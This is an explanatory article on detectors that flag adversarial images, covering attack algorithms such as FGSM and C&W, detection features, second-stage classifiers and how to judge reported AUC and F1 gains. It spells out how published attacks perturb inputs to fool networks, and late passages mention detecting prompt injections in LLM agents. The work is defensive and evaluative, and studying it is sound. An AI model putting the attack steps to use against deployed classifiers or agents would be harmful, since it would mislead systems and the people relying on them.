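# Second-stage classifiers for adversarial example detection and how to judge their reported gains

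## How does a second-stage detector work?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually by very little, so that a neural network misjudges it. According to the US standards agency NIST (2025), the altered sample must stay close to the original by some measure of distance, and the model's prediction must change in the way the attacker wants. Zhang and Li (2018), in *Adversarial Examples*, reproduce the standard example, in which a network labels a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence, then labels it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence after a change too slight for people to notice.

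Slight changes to an input can change a classifier's output because their effects add up. Zhang and Li give the example of a linear classifier with ten inputs and weights of plus or minus one. On the original input its raw score is −3, which corresponds to a 5% probability of class 1. Shifting each of the ten inputs by 0.5 in the direction that raises the score increases it by 5 to 2, a probability of 88%. An image has thousands of pixels, so each can change far less. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that similar near-linear behaviour is the main reason deep networks are vulnerable too, though researchers still dispute this explanation.

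A defender can retrain a network to resist adversarial inputs, or leave it unchanged and screen its inputs with a second-stage detector. The detector computes a few numbers, called detection features, from an input or from the response of the network under attack (the base network). These features should differ between attacked inputs and benign ones, which nobody has attacked but which may contain harmless random noise. A much smaller model, the second-stage classifier, then uses the features to label the input as attacked or benign. This general approach is still common. According to *Learning to Verify* (2026), most detectors depend on a score that their designers either train or calculate from the base network's internal response.

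### The attacks

Researchers need attacked inputs to train a detector and more of them to test it. Descriptions of how they make these inputs often use two measures of perturbation size. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and attacked inputs, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

Some attacks fix the size of the perturbation beforehand and do as much damage as they can within it. *AttackBench* (2024), a comparison of attack algorithms, calls these fixed-budget attacks. The simplest is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues. It works out how the base network's loss J, the error measure that training drives down, responds to each pixel of the image x with label y. It then moves every pixel by the same small amount ε in the direction that raises the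 loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J(x, y))

The attack consists of that single step. With ε = 0.1, Goodfellow and colleagues used it to drive a convolutional network to an 87.15% error rate on a preprocessed version of CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The basic iterative method (BIM) repeats the step many times, clipping the image to within ε of the original after each one. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Madry and colleagues describe in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), is similar. It steps in a direction that increases the loss, projects the result back into the permitted region, and often starts from a random point near the original.

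Other attacks search for the smallest perturbation that produces a wrong label. DeepFool, by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), replaces the network near the current image with a linear approximation, steps to the nearest boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the label flips. Because it relies on approximations, the perturbation it finds is small but not necessarily the smallest. The Carlini-Wagner attack (C&W), from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), uses gradient descent to minimise the squared L2 distance plus a penalty for failing to reach the wrong class. The setting κ (kappa) controls by how much the wrong class must outscore the others. Balancing distance against the penalty takes many steps, as *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) notes.

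AutoAttack is a set of four attacks that Croce and Hein (2020) combined in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step size, and a third, Square Attack, is a random search that needs only the network's output scores. These three work within a fixed perturbation budget, while the fourth, FAB, minimises the perturbation. AutoAttack counts an input as broken if any of the four succeeds. It measured lower robustness than the original papers had reported for all but one of 49 defended networks, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still describes it as a popular benchmark.

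Whether an attack makes a change of fixed size or the smallest change that works depends on how people run it as well as on which attack it is. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, ran BIM in two ways. One version stopped as soon as the label flipped, and the other ran for a fixed number of steps. On CIFAR-10, the early-stopping version moved images by an average L2 distance of 0.48, and the fixed-step version moved them by 2.14. A description of an attack set, the adversarial examples used to train or test a detector, therefore needs to state the method, the strength and the number of examples.

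### From image to verdict

An attacker might slightly alter a photograph of a truck until the base network labels it a car. *Unity is strength* (Craighero, Angaroni and colleagues, 2021) presents ENAD, a detector with a fairly typical layout, which would process the photograph as follows.

The base network processes the image as usual, and each layer produces a large set of numbers called activations. ENAD records the activations at four depths and averages each channel (one filter's response across the picture) down to a single value. At each depth, it then calculates three scores for how far the image lies from the training images, which gives twelve detection features for the truck image. The second-stage classifier, here logistic regression, combines these features into one probability that the image is adversarial. If the probability exceeds a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags the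 image as adversarial, and whoever runs the system can reject the label "car". Otherwise, the system keeps the label.

Much of the appeal of a second-stage detector is that it compresses the data it classifies. DeClaW, the detector in *Using Anomaly Feature Vectors* (Manohar-Alers, Feng and colleagues, 2021), summarises one hidden layer in 176 features, where an earlier detector took in about 16,000 raw activations. Its second-stage network trains in a few passes over the data, and on CIFAR-10 it correctly labelled 96% of adversarial images and 93% of clean ones. *NCCR* (2025) goes further and trains a classifier on a single feature.

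The second-stage classifier learns from labelled examples, which most work on hidden-layer features produces in the same way. Researchers start with images that the base network classifies correctly, since an attacker has no reason to alter an image that the network already misclassifies. From each image they make an attacked copy and a copy with random noise about as large as the attack's perturbation. They label the attacked copies "adversarial" and both the originals and the noisy copies "benign". Without the noisy copies, a classifier could score well just by detecting that the pixels had been changed.

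### The detection features

Several features are based on the geometry of natural images, which fill only a tiny part of the space of all possible pixel combinations. That part is something like a thin curved sheet, and each class has its own piece of it. An attack changes the classifier's label without changing what the image shows, so it probably pushes the image off the sheet.

Kernel density measures how densely training images surround the image being tested. Feinman and colleagues compare the image's activations in the last hidden layer with those of the training images in the predicted class. Each training image at distance d contributes exp(−d²/σ²), which is close to one when it is near and close to zero when it is far, and the density is the sum of these contributions. The truck labelled "car" should lie far from the training cars and get a low density. The estimate depends heavily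 on the bandwidth σ. If σ is too small, the estimate is spiky with gaps between training images, and if it is too large, the differences between dense and sparse regions are smoothed away.

Dropout uncertainty measures how steady a network's prediction is. Dropout switches off a random share of the network's units, and engineers normally use it only during training. Feinman and colleagues left it on after training, ran each image through the network 50 times with different units off, and took the variance of the outputs. The outputs tend to vary more for images near a class boundary.

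The two features, uncertainty and density, fail in different cases. In the CIFAR-10 runs where BIM continued well past the decision boundary, only 4.0% of attacked images had higher uncertainty than their originals, because the attack had pushed them far into a region where the network's predictions vary little. However, 98.8% of the attacked images had lower density than their originals.

Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) estimates how fast the data fill the space around a point. Double the radius of a disc and its area grows by a factor of 4, or 2²; double the radius of a ball and its volume grows by 8, or 2³. The exponent is the dimension. Counting how quickly neighbours accumulate with distance gives an estimate of the same exponent for data. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, brought LID to adversarial detection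 with this estimator, where r₁ to r_k are the distances from x to its k nearest neighbours in increasing order:

LID(x) = −[ (1/k) · Σ log(rᵢ / r_k) ]⁻¹, summing over i = 1 to k

Suppose k is 4 and a benign image has neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4. The natural logarithms of 1/4, 2/4, 3/4 and 4/4 are −1.386, −0.693, −0.288 and 0. Their mean is −0.592, so the LID is 1/0.592, or about 1.7. Now suppose an attacked image has neighbours at 3.0, 3.4, 3.7 and 4.0. The mean logarithm is −0.132 and the LID about 7.6. The farthest neighbour is at distance 4 both times. What differs is that the attacked image has nobody close by and then a sudden crowd, as happens in a space of many dimensions. (A later variant, multiLID, keeps the k logarithms separate instead of averaging them.)

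Ma and colleagues expect attacked images to have high LID values because their neighbours come from more than one sheet of the data, and these sheets together span more dimensions than any single one. They also illustrate a case where density cannot distinguish an attacked point from a normal one. Both points have the same number of neighbours, mean neighbour distance and kernel density, but the LID estimate is 4.36 for the attacked point and 1.53 for the normal one.

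The LID detector computes one value per layer from that layer's activations. Searching the whole training set for neighbours would be slow, so Ma and colleagues search a random batch of 100 normal images and set k, the number of neighbours, to 20 or 30 depending on the dataset. Their CIFAR-10 network has 26 transformation layers by their count, so each image yields 26 features. LID began to separate attacked from normal images only in the dense layers near the end of the network, and did so best at the last one.

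Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image's activations h lie from the average μ of a class, allowing for how much the activations normally vary in each direction. With Σ for the covariance matrix, which records that variation, it is

(h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

A deviation of 2 adds 2²/4 = 1 to the squared Mahalanobis distance in a direction where the variance is 4, but 2²/0.25 = 16 where the variance is 0.25. An attack that disturbs the activations in a direction where normal images hardly differ therefore stands out, even if the disturbance is small. ENAD combines Mahalanobis distance and LID with a third score from a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around the normal data.

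A detector can use an image's Fourier spectrum, which is computed without the base network. A Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves, from slow changes of brightness to fine pixel-to-pixel texture, and many attacks add energy at the fine end. *FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) splits the image's spectrum into low, middle and high bands and measures each band's share of the energy and the spectrum's shape. These measurements make up 9 of its 51 features, and most of the others describe edges and brightness gradients. A detector that uses only the image works with any base network, but it has no information about whether an input fooled the one in use.

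### The second-stage classifiers

Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and a constant to get a score s, and converts s to the probability that the input is adversarial, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). In a made-up example, the only feature is LID, its weight is 0.8, and the constant is −4. The benign image above, with LID 1.7, scores about −2.6 and gets a probability of 0.07. The attacked image, with LID 7.6, scores about 2.1 and gets 0.89. With two features, the inputs with a probability of exactly 0.5 form a straight line, and with more features they form a plane. Raising a given feature always moves the probability in the same direction, whatever the other features are.

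A support vector machine looks for the boundary that leaves the widest margin between the two classes. With a radial (Gaussian) kernel, it computes the similarity between a new input and each stored training example as exp(−γd²), where d is the distance between their lists of features. With γ = 1, an example at distance 0.5 has a similarity of 0.78 and one at distance 2 has a similarity of 0.02. The score is a weighted sum of these similarities minus a constant, so nearby examples affect it most. The boundary can curve or enclose an isolated group of attacked inputs.

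A random forest averages the votes of many decision trees. Each tree reaches its vote through a sequence of cut-offs. For example, it might test whether LID in layer 20 is above 5 and, if so, whether density is below 0.3. Because the second cut-off can differ between branches, one feature's effect can depend on the value of another. Each tree is trained on a random resample of the training data, with a random choice of features at each split. Boosting also combines decision trees, but adds them one after another so that each corrects the errors that remain.

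Small neural networks pass the features through one or two layers of units, each of which computes a weighted sum and applies a nonlinear function to it. They can also produce curved boundaries. These networks are small compared with the base network. Yang and colleagues, for example, use two hidden layers of 64 and 32 units.

Yang and colleagues tested three classifiers on the same 51 features. On FGSM images, the radial support vector machine reached an F1 of 97.85%, the neural network 99.60% and boosted trees 99.75%. All three are non-linear, so the comparison has no linear baseline.

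### Counting hits and false alarms

F1 and the other usual measures are easiest to follow on a small case. Suppose a detector gives ten inputs, five of them adversarial, the following scores:

| Inputs | Detector scores |
| --- | --- |
| Adversarial | 0.95, 0.90, 0.75, 0.60, 0.30 |
| Benign | 0.80, 0.55, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the confusion table counts the four possible outcomes:

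| | Flagged as adversarial | Passed as benign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial | 4 true positives | 1 false negative |
| Benign | 2 false positives | 3 true negatives |

The true-positive rate, also called recall, is the share of adversarial inputs that the detector flags, here 4/5 or 0.80. The false-positive rate is the share of benign inputs that it flags, here 2/5 or 0.40. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are adversarial, here 4/6 or about 0.67. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.67 × 0.80 / (0.67 + 0.80), or about 0.73. A harmonic mean is closer to the lower of its two values, so a detector cannot get a high F1 by flagging everything in a mostly benign stream.

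All of these metrics depend on the threshold. Raising it to 0.58 lets the benign input at 0.55 pass and increases both precision and F1 to 0.80, although no input's score has changed.

The ROC curve removes the dependence on a single threshold by using all of them. It plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold falls from high to low. For the ten inputs, the true-positive rate reaches 0.40 before the first false alarm, 0.80 at a false-positive rate of 0.20, and 1.0 at a false-positive rate of 0.60. AUC is the area under this curve, and it equals the probability that a random adversarial input scores higher than a random benign one. In the example, the five adversarial inputs, from highest score to lowest, outscore 5, 5, 4, 4 and 2 benign inputs. The adversarial input therefore scores higher in 20 of the 25 possible pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.80. Guessing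 gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. However, AUC also averages over thresholds that nobody would use in practice.

### The first designs

In 2017, Feinman and colleagues built three detectors for each dataset: a threshold on dropout uncertainty, a threshold on kernel density, and a logistic regression on both features, each rescaled to a common spread. The combination did better than either feature alone, which fits the finding that the two fail on different attacks. Over all attacks, its AUC was 0.926 on MNIST (handwritten digits), 0.855 on CIFAR-10 and 0.902 on SVHN (photographed house numbers).

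The averages cover a wide range of AUCs. On CIFAR-10, the AUC was 0.722 for FGSM, 0.811 for the BIM version that stopped at the boundary and 0.954 for the version that continued past it. The logistic regression was trained on examples of every attack in the test, so these figures are no evidence of how well it detects attacks absent from its training data. Feinman and colleagues describe the method as oblivious to the attack algorithm, but that is true only of the two features.

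Ma and colleagues asked a narrower question a year later: does LID carry more information about attacks than density and uncertainty do? To answer it they deliberately left the second-stage classifier alone. They kept logistic regression, as in the earlier work, kept the recipe of normal, noisy and attacked copies, and swapped only the features. They describe the result as a baseline for testing LID and leave robust detection to future work. For each attack they trained on 80% of the usable images and tested on the other 20%. These are the AUCs on CIFAR-10 for four of the five attacks:

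| Features | Fast gradient | BIM, stopped at boundary | BIM, fixed steps | C&W |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kernel density | 0.649 | 0.684 | 0.987 | 0.914 |
| Dropout uncertainty | 0.705 | 0.816 | 0.973 | 0.914 |
| Both | 0.704 | 0.813 | 0.989 | 0.938 |
| LID | 0.824 | 0.825 | 0.998 | 0.989 |

LID ranked first in every column. Its lead is large for the fast gradient attack and substantial for C&W, but under 0.01 for BIM stopped at the decision boundary. That last result hardly fits the "large margins" that Ma and colleagues report in every case.

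Holding the classifier fixed was the right design for their question, since a better classifier could otherwise have produced the gain. But the LID detector used 26 numbers per image, while dropout uncertainty as Feinman and colleagues define it gives only one, so some of LID's lead may come from having a measurement at every layer. The LID training procedure ends with "a classifier (such as logistic regression)", so any other classifier, including a nonlinear one, could be used instead.

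## Why can a non-linear classifier score higher on the same features?

Every second-stage classifier turns an input's detection features into a single score, and the ROC curve and AUC depend only on how that score orders the inputs. Two classifiers with the same features therefore differ in AUC only if they order the inputs differently. Logistic regression ranks inputs by a weighted sum of their features, and for some features no weighted sum produces the best possible order. A non-linear classifier can score higher in those cases because it isn't limited to weighted sums.

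### The best possible order

The best order ranks inputs by their likelihood ratio, which compares how common a set of feature values x is among adversarial inputs and among benign ones:

Λ(x) = p(x | adversarial) / p(x | benign)

If 20% of attacked images and 1% of benign images have an LID between 7 and 8, the ratio Λ in that range is 20. Flagging the range catches 20% of the attacks and adds 1 percentage point to the false-positive rate, so Λ is the share of attacks caught per unit of false alarms. If the detector's operator accepts a false-positive rate of 5%, the detector catches the most attacks by flagging the ranges with the highest Λ first until the rate reaches 5%. Any other rule with the same limit replaces some of these ranges with ones that have a lower Λ, so it cannot catch more.

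The Neyman-Pearson lemma, which Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933, implies that no score's ROC curve can rise above that of the likelihood ratio. AUC therefore has a maximum for any given features and mix of attacks. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) includes a proof of the lemma.

A classifier reaches the highest possible AUC if it ranks inputs in the same order as Λ, even if all its probability estimates are wrong. *Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics* notes that applying a strictly increasing function to a score leaves its ROC curve unchanged. The logarithm of Λ and the probability that an input is adversarial both increase with Λ, so they give the same AUC as Λ.

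A non-linear classifier can recover information that a linear one leaves unused, but it cannot add information that the features lack. If an attack leaves a feature's distribution unchanged, Λ is 1 everywhere, and every classifier on that feature has a true AUC of 0.5. Guyon and Elisseeff (2003) make the related point in *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection* that mutual information, a measure of how much information the features carry about the label, bounds the error rate of any predictor.

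### When a linear classifier is enough

Logistic regression can reach the ceiling if log Λ is itself a weighted sum of the features. This happens, for example, when the features of both classes follow Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions with the same covariance. Let the adversarial inputs have mean μ₁ and covariance Σ₁, and the benign ones μ₀ and Σ₀. Then

log Λ(x) = ½(x − μ₀)ᵀ Σ₀⁻¹ (x − μ₀) − ½(x − μ₁)ᵀ Σ₁⁻¹ (x − μ₁) + constant

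The two terms are half the squared Mahalanobis distances from x to the benign mean and to the adversarial mean. Multiplying them out produces two quadratic terms, ½xᵀΣ₀⁻¹x and −½xᵀΣ₁⁻¹x. If the covariances are equal, these cancel and leave a linear term, (μ₁ − μ₀)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ x, plus a constant. Otherwise, a quadratic term remains and the best boundary is curved. scikit-learn's guide *Linear and Quadratic Discriminant Analysis* derives a classifier from each case. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) points out that equal covariance is sufficient but not necessary for a linear boundary, so logistic regression can also be optimal on features that are not Gaussian.

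An example with one feature shows how linear and non-linear classifiers can differ. Write N(m, v) for a Gaussian with mean m and variance v, and let benign inputs follow N(0, 1). If an attack shifts the feature to N(2, 1), the log-likelihood ratio is log Λ = 2x − 2, so ranking by the feature itself is optimal and gives an AUC of 0.92. If the attack instead leaves the mean at 0 and raises the variance to 9, log Λ is about 0.44x² − 1.10. A linear classifier can then do no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.50, while a non-linear classifier can rank by the feature's absolute value and reach 0.80.

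### Attacks on both sides of the benign inputs

The loss can be much larger when attacks push a feature in two directions. Suppose that benign inputs again follow N(0, 1), and that half the adversarial inputs follow N(−3, 1) and half N(3, 1). Cutting the range at −1.5 and 1.5 gives these shares:

| Feature value | Benign inputs | Adversarial inputs | Likelihood ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below −1.5 | 6.7% | 46.7% | 7.0 |
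| −1.5 to 1.5 | 86.6% | 6.7% | 0.08 |
| Above 1.5 | 6.7% | 46.7% | 7.0 |

A good detector has to rank inputs at both ends of the feature's range above those in the middle, but logistic regression on this one feature can only rank inputs from low to high or from high to low. If it ranks them from low to high, an adversarial input from the upper group outscores a random benign input with probability 0.983, and one from the lower group does so with probability 0.017. The AUC is the average of these two probabilities, 0.50.

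Ranking by absolute value gives an AUC of about 0.967. Take an adversarial value A from the upper group and a benign value B. The absolute value of A is larger than that of B exactly when A − B and A + B have the same sign. Both follow N(3, 2), they are independent, and each is positive with probability 0.983, so their signs agree with probability 0.983² + 0.017², or about 0.967. By symmetry, the lower group gives the same result. The log-likelihood ratio, log Λ = log cosh(3x) − 4.5, increases with the absolute value of x, so no classifier on this feature can have a higher true AUC. A report of a true AUC of 0.99 on this feature would have to be mistaken.

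F1 improves too. With equal numbers of benign and adversarial inputs, F1 equals 2 × TPR / (1 + TPR + FPR), where TPR and FPR are the true- and false-positive rates. Flagging inputs whose feature has an absolute value above 1.5 gives a TPR of 0.933, an FPR of 0.134 and an F1 of about 0.90. No single cut-off on the raw feature gives an F1 above 0.67, which is the score from flagging every input.

The raw feature is more useful than its AUC suggests. Flagging only values above 1.5 catches 47% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 7%. The ROC curve starts well above the diagonal and later drops below it, and the areas between the curve and the diagonal cancel out in the AUC. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* advises scepticism about AUC because curves with very different shapes can have the same area.

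The mix of attacks determines how much the non-linear ranking gains. If the attack set contained only the upper group, log Λ would be 3x − 4.5, and ranking by the raw feature would give an AUC of 0.983, compared with 0.967 for ranking by the absolute value. When both kinds of attack are pooled, ranking by the absolute value gives an AUC 0.47 higher than ranking by the raw feature.

Dropout uncertainty tends to rise near a class boundary but fall far beyond it, as Feinman and colleagues found with BIM. A detector that has to catch adversarial images in both regions may need to flag unusually low as well as unusually high uncertainty.

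Uelwer, Michels and De Candido (2021), in *Learning to Detect Adversarial Examples Based on Class Scores*, tested detectors on pooled attacks. Their features were the class scores, the ten numbers that a CIFAR-10 network outputs, one per class. An earlier detector by Kwon and colleagues had set a single threshold on the gap between the two highest scores. Uelwer and colleagues trained a support vector machine with a radial kernel on all ten scores and compared the two. Their F1 scores on VGG19, one of three base networks, were:

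| Attack set | Threshold on the gap | Radial-kernel SVM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | 68.43% | 82.05% |
| BIM | 84.47% | 98.69% |
| C&W | 89.99% | 90.16% |
| Boundary attack | 97.44% | 96.25% |
| C&W and BIM | 54.80% | 90.08% |
| Boundary attack and BIM | 63.73% | 95.85% |

The detectors performed equally well on C&W alone, but pooling C&W with BIM cut the threshold's F1 to 54.80%, lower than flagging every input would score on balanced data. The two attacks probably move the gap in opposite directions. The threshold classified 89.90% of inputs correctly on C&W and 85.20% on BIM. If both attacks had moved the gap in the same direction, some single cut-off would have classified at least 80% of the pooled inputs correctly, but the fitted one reached only 67.38%. The SVM had a similar advantage on the other two networks, with F1 rising from 59.66% to 83.92% on GoogLeNet and from 60.49% to 88.40%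 on ResNet18.

The SVM also used ten scores, while the threshold used only one, so the gain may come partly from the extra features. A logistic regression on the ten scores would have helped to separate the effect of the extra features from that of the non-linear classifier, but the comparison does not include one.

The SVM scored about one point lower than the threshold on all three networks for the boundary attack, which uses only the base network's predicted label. The SVM must have lost that point in training or tuning, because the gap can be calculated from the ten scores, so the best possible ranking from the scores is at least as good as the best from the gap.

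### Features that only work together

Two features can be useless individually but informative together. Guyon and Elisseeff illustrate this with four clusters of points at the corners of a square, where diagonally opposite corners belong to the same class. A hypothetical detector might use scores from two layers that are both high or both low on benign images, but one high and one low on adversarial images. Let the benign inputs cluster around (2, 2) and (−2, −2) and the adversarial ones around (2, −2) and (−2, 2), with a variance of 1 in each direction.

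Each feature then has the same distribution in both classes. Any weighted sum of the two features is distributed symmetrically around zero in both classes, so its AUC is 0.50. But flagging inputs whose two features have opposite signs catches 95.6% of the attacks at a false-positive rate of 4.4%.

Logistic regression can also use the same rule when given the product of the two features as a third feature, and in the two-sided example it reaches the ceiling when given the square. Guyon and Elisseeff recommend adding products when features may depend on one another. A gain over plain logistic regression could therefore shrink or vanish against a logistic regression that includes squares and products.

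### What trees, kernels and small networks can represent

A decision tree divides the feature space into boxes. For the two-sided feature, it needs two cuts, at −1.5 and 1.5, which produce the three ranges in the table of shares. For the pair of features, it needs a cut at zero on the first feature, then a cut at zero on the second in each branch. This small tree can be hard to find because most training methods choose the cut that gives the largest immediate improvement, and here the first cut alone gives none.

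Decision trees represent slanted boundaries poorly. In another example from Guyon and Elisseeff, two features each have a variance of 1, with class centres at −1 and 1. Either feature alone gives an AUC of 0.92, and their sum gives 0.98 because the noise partly averages out. Logistic regression needs only two equal weights to represent the sum. A tree must approximate the slanted line with a staircase, and it needs enough training data to place every step. A random forest, which later work usually pairs with multiLID, smooths the staircase by averaging many trees.

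With a radial kernel, a support vector machine builds its score from bumps centred on stored training examples. Suppose γ = 1 and the machine stores adversarial examples at −3 and 3 with weights of 1 and a benign example at 0 with a weight of −1. The score is close to −1 at 0 and close to 1 at −3 and 3, and it crosses zero at about −1.5 and 1.5. It also falls towards zero at a value such as 8, far from every stored example, although such an input is even more likely to be adversarial. A larger γ makes the bumps narrower. If γ is too large, the score is close to zero between training examples, and the classifier has little basis for classifying inputs there.

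Small neural networks build bent surfaces from simple units, which often compute a weighted sum and replace it with zero if it is negative. Two such units can produce the absolute value of x, since |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x). Four can produce |x₁ − x₂| − |x₁ + x₂|, which is positive exactly when x₁ and x₂ have opposite signs. A very small network can therefore represent both examples, although training still has to find the right weights.

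### The cost of flexibility

A more flexible classifier usually has less bias and more variance. Bias is the error that would remain even with unlimited training data, because the classifier cannot represent the best boundary. Variance is the error that arises because the boundary depends on which training sample was drawn. In the two-sided example, logistic regression on the raw feature has a large bias. A flexible classifier can remove most of it, but has more to estimate. With the 26 LID features that Ma and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, logistic regression fits 27 numbers, one weight per feature and a constant. If every square and pairwise product is added as a feature, it fits 378.

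The amount of training data therefore affects which classifier scores higher. *StatPatternRecognition*, which describes a software package for particle physics, states that on Gaussian data the quadratic classifier does at least as well as the linear one if there are enough points to estimate the covariances reliably. Guyon and Elisseeff warn that overfitting gets worse when there are many features and few examples. They advise trying a linear predictor first, reducing the features, and then checking whether a non-linear predictor improves the result.

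Averaging reduces variance, which is why a random forest usually does better than one of its trees. In *RAID*, Eniser, Christakis and Wüstholz (2020) tested detectors that monitor 64 randomly chosen neurons of the base network, and forests had a higher AUC than single trees on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Going from 32 trees to 64 raised AUC by at most 0.01, and going to 128 didn't raise it further. The comparison had no linear classifier, so it doesn't show whether these features need a non-linear boundary.

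### Linear and non-linear classifiers on real attacks

On a strong, simple attack, logistic regression can beat every alternative. Harder, Pfreundt and colleagues (2021), in *SpectralDefense*, attacked CIFAR-10 images with FGSM and used the strength of each wave in an image's Fourier spectrum as features, about 3,000 per image. They trained six classifiers on these features:

| Classifier | Accuracy |
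| --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | 98.1% |
| Random forest | 97.8% |
| Support vector machine | 96.1% |
| Single decision tree | 95.2% |
| Naive Bayes | 93.9% |
| Nearest neighbours | 72.5% |

The test set had about 3,200 inputs, so logistic regression's lead over the random forest is roughly ten images. FGSM changes every pixel by the same amount and probably shifts many of the features slightly in a consistent direction. A weighted sum combines many small shifts well, as it did with the two noisy features above.

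Harder and colleagues, by contrast, report that a radial-kernel SVM improved on logistic regression for DeepFool and C&W, two attacks that are more difficult to detect, on CIFAR-100. The features came from the spectra of the base network's internal activations. Using the magnitudes of these spectra, the SVM reached an AUC of 91.0% on DeepFool and 93.0% on C&W. They give no logistic-regression figures for the same features, so the size of the improvement is unknown. For these two attacks they also took features from the last activation layer alone, whereas elsewhere they combined several layers. Comparing these results with those for other attacks or for CIFAR-10 therefore does not isolate the classifier's effect.

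Changing the features had a large effect even with the same classifier. On C&W images from CIFAR-10, logistic regression had an AUC of 56.1% when it used the strengths in the image's own spectrum. Its AUC was 93.3% when it used the phases of the waves in the internal activations, where phase records the position of each wave's peaks. The image spectrum may contain more information about C&W than logistic regression could extract.

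Lorenz, Harder and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain*, compared logistic regression and random forests directly on the same Fourier features. On CIFAR-10, with spectra of the internal activations, the forest's advantage in F1 grew as the permitted change per pixel shrank:

| Largest change per pixel | Logistic regression | Random forest |
| --- | --- | --- |
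| 8/255 | 97.2% | 99.0% |
| 4/255 | 83.7% | 96.4% |
| 2/255 | 62.9% | 85.8% |

With the spectrum of the image itself, logistic regression scored slightly higher at the two smaller attack strengths, with 94.8% against 93.8% at 4/255 and 86.3% against 85.0% at 2/255. The base network, images and attack stayed the same, so which classifier scored higher depended on the features.

On ImageNet, a collection of larger and more varied photographs, logistic regression also did better than the forest with the internal activations. Lorenz and colleagues suggest that the forest overfitted because there were so many features. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the forest won on CIFAR-10, where single layers of their network supply up to 327,680 values and they trained and tested on only 1,500 samples per attack. Logistic regression can also overfit when there are more features than training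 examples.

Three papers from 2026 compare linear and non-linear classifiers on related detection problems. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* looks for attacks on AI agents in records of their calls to software tools. It summarises the text of each record as 1,536 features. On one of three datasets, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.917, matching the best of the neural networks that also used the links between calls. Random forests and boosted trees scored 0.06 to 0.08 higher. Their lead over the networks was smaller on the other two datasets.

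In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026), a linear classifier outperformed small neural networks at detecting whether a language model had read prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in outside material. The classifiers used the model's internal activations. Averaged over four layers, the linear classifier had an AUC of 0.964 on held-out data, compared with 0.897 for one type of network. Another type had a lower AUC at its best layer than the linear classifier had at its worst. All the classifiers used the same learning rate and ten passes over the data, so tuning each one separately might have narrowed the difference.

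*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses 166 features, from measurements such as power and memory use, to recognise when hardware is training a machine-learning model. Logistic regression scored 89.8%, a radial-kernel SVM 96.2% and tree ensembles about 2 points more. The paper attributes the linear classifier's lower score to interactions between features. However, individual features could produce the same gap without any interaction if, for example, high and low values both indicated the same class. Giving logistic regression a flexible curve for each feature, but no products of features, would help to tell the two explanations apart, because any gap that remained would be better evidence of interactions.

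## How much of a reported gain comes from the classifier?

A new detector usually differs from its predecessor in several ways. It may use new features, take them from different layers of the base network, and pass them to a different second-stage classifier. A higher AUC or F1 reflects the combined effect of these changes. Measuring the classifier's contribution requires changing only the classifier and keeping everything else the same.

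Lorenz, Keuper and Keuper (2022), in *Unfolding Local Growth Rate Estimates for (Almost) Perfect Adversarial Detection*, partly separated the classifier's contribution from that of the features. Their method, multiLID, replaces the LID features and logistic regression of Ma and colleagues with a longer list of features and a random forest. They reported an AUC and F1 of 100% in every test. They also published some of the intermediate results, in which the new features produced nearly all of the gain before the random forest replaced logistic regression.

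### From one number to twenty

LID condenses the distances from an input to its k nearest neighbours into a single number per layer, while multiLID keeps one number per neighbour. With r₁ to r_k again for the distances in increasing order, the i-th feature is

multiLID(x)[i] = −log(rᵢ / r_k), for i = 1 to k

LID is 1 divided by the average of these k numbers. Quite different sets of distances can have the same average, as in this made-up example with k = 4:

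| | Neighbour distances | multiLID | LID |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Image A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1.39, 0.69, 0.29, 0 | 1.7 |
| Image B | 0.5, 3.2, 3.75, 4 | 2.08, 0.22, 0.06, 0 | 1.7 |

Image A, the benign image from the earlier LID example, has evenly spaced neighbours. Image B has one very close neighbour, then a wide gap before the other three. Both lists of multiLID values add up to 2.37, so both images have an LID of 4/2.37, or about 1.7. No classifier can tell A from B by their LID, but a logistic regression on the multiLID features can separate them using only the first value.

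The last multiLID value is always zero, because it compares the farthest neighbour with itself. Lorenz's 2024 doctoral thesis, *Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, gives the formula with an extra exponent of −1, which would mean dividing by zero for that neighbour. The exponent is probably a misprint, and *Detecting Images Generated by Deep Diffusion Models using their Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2023), which applies multiLID to AI-generated images, gives the formula without it.

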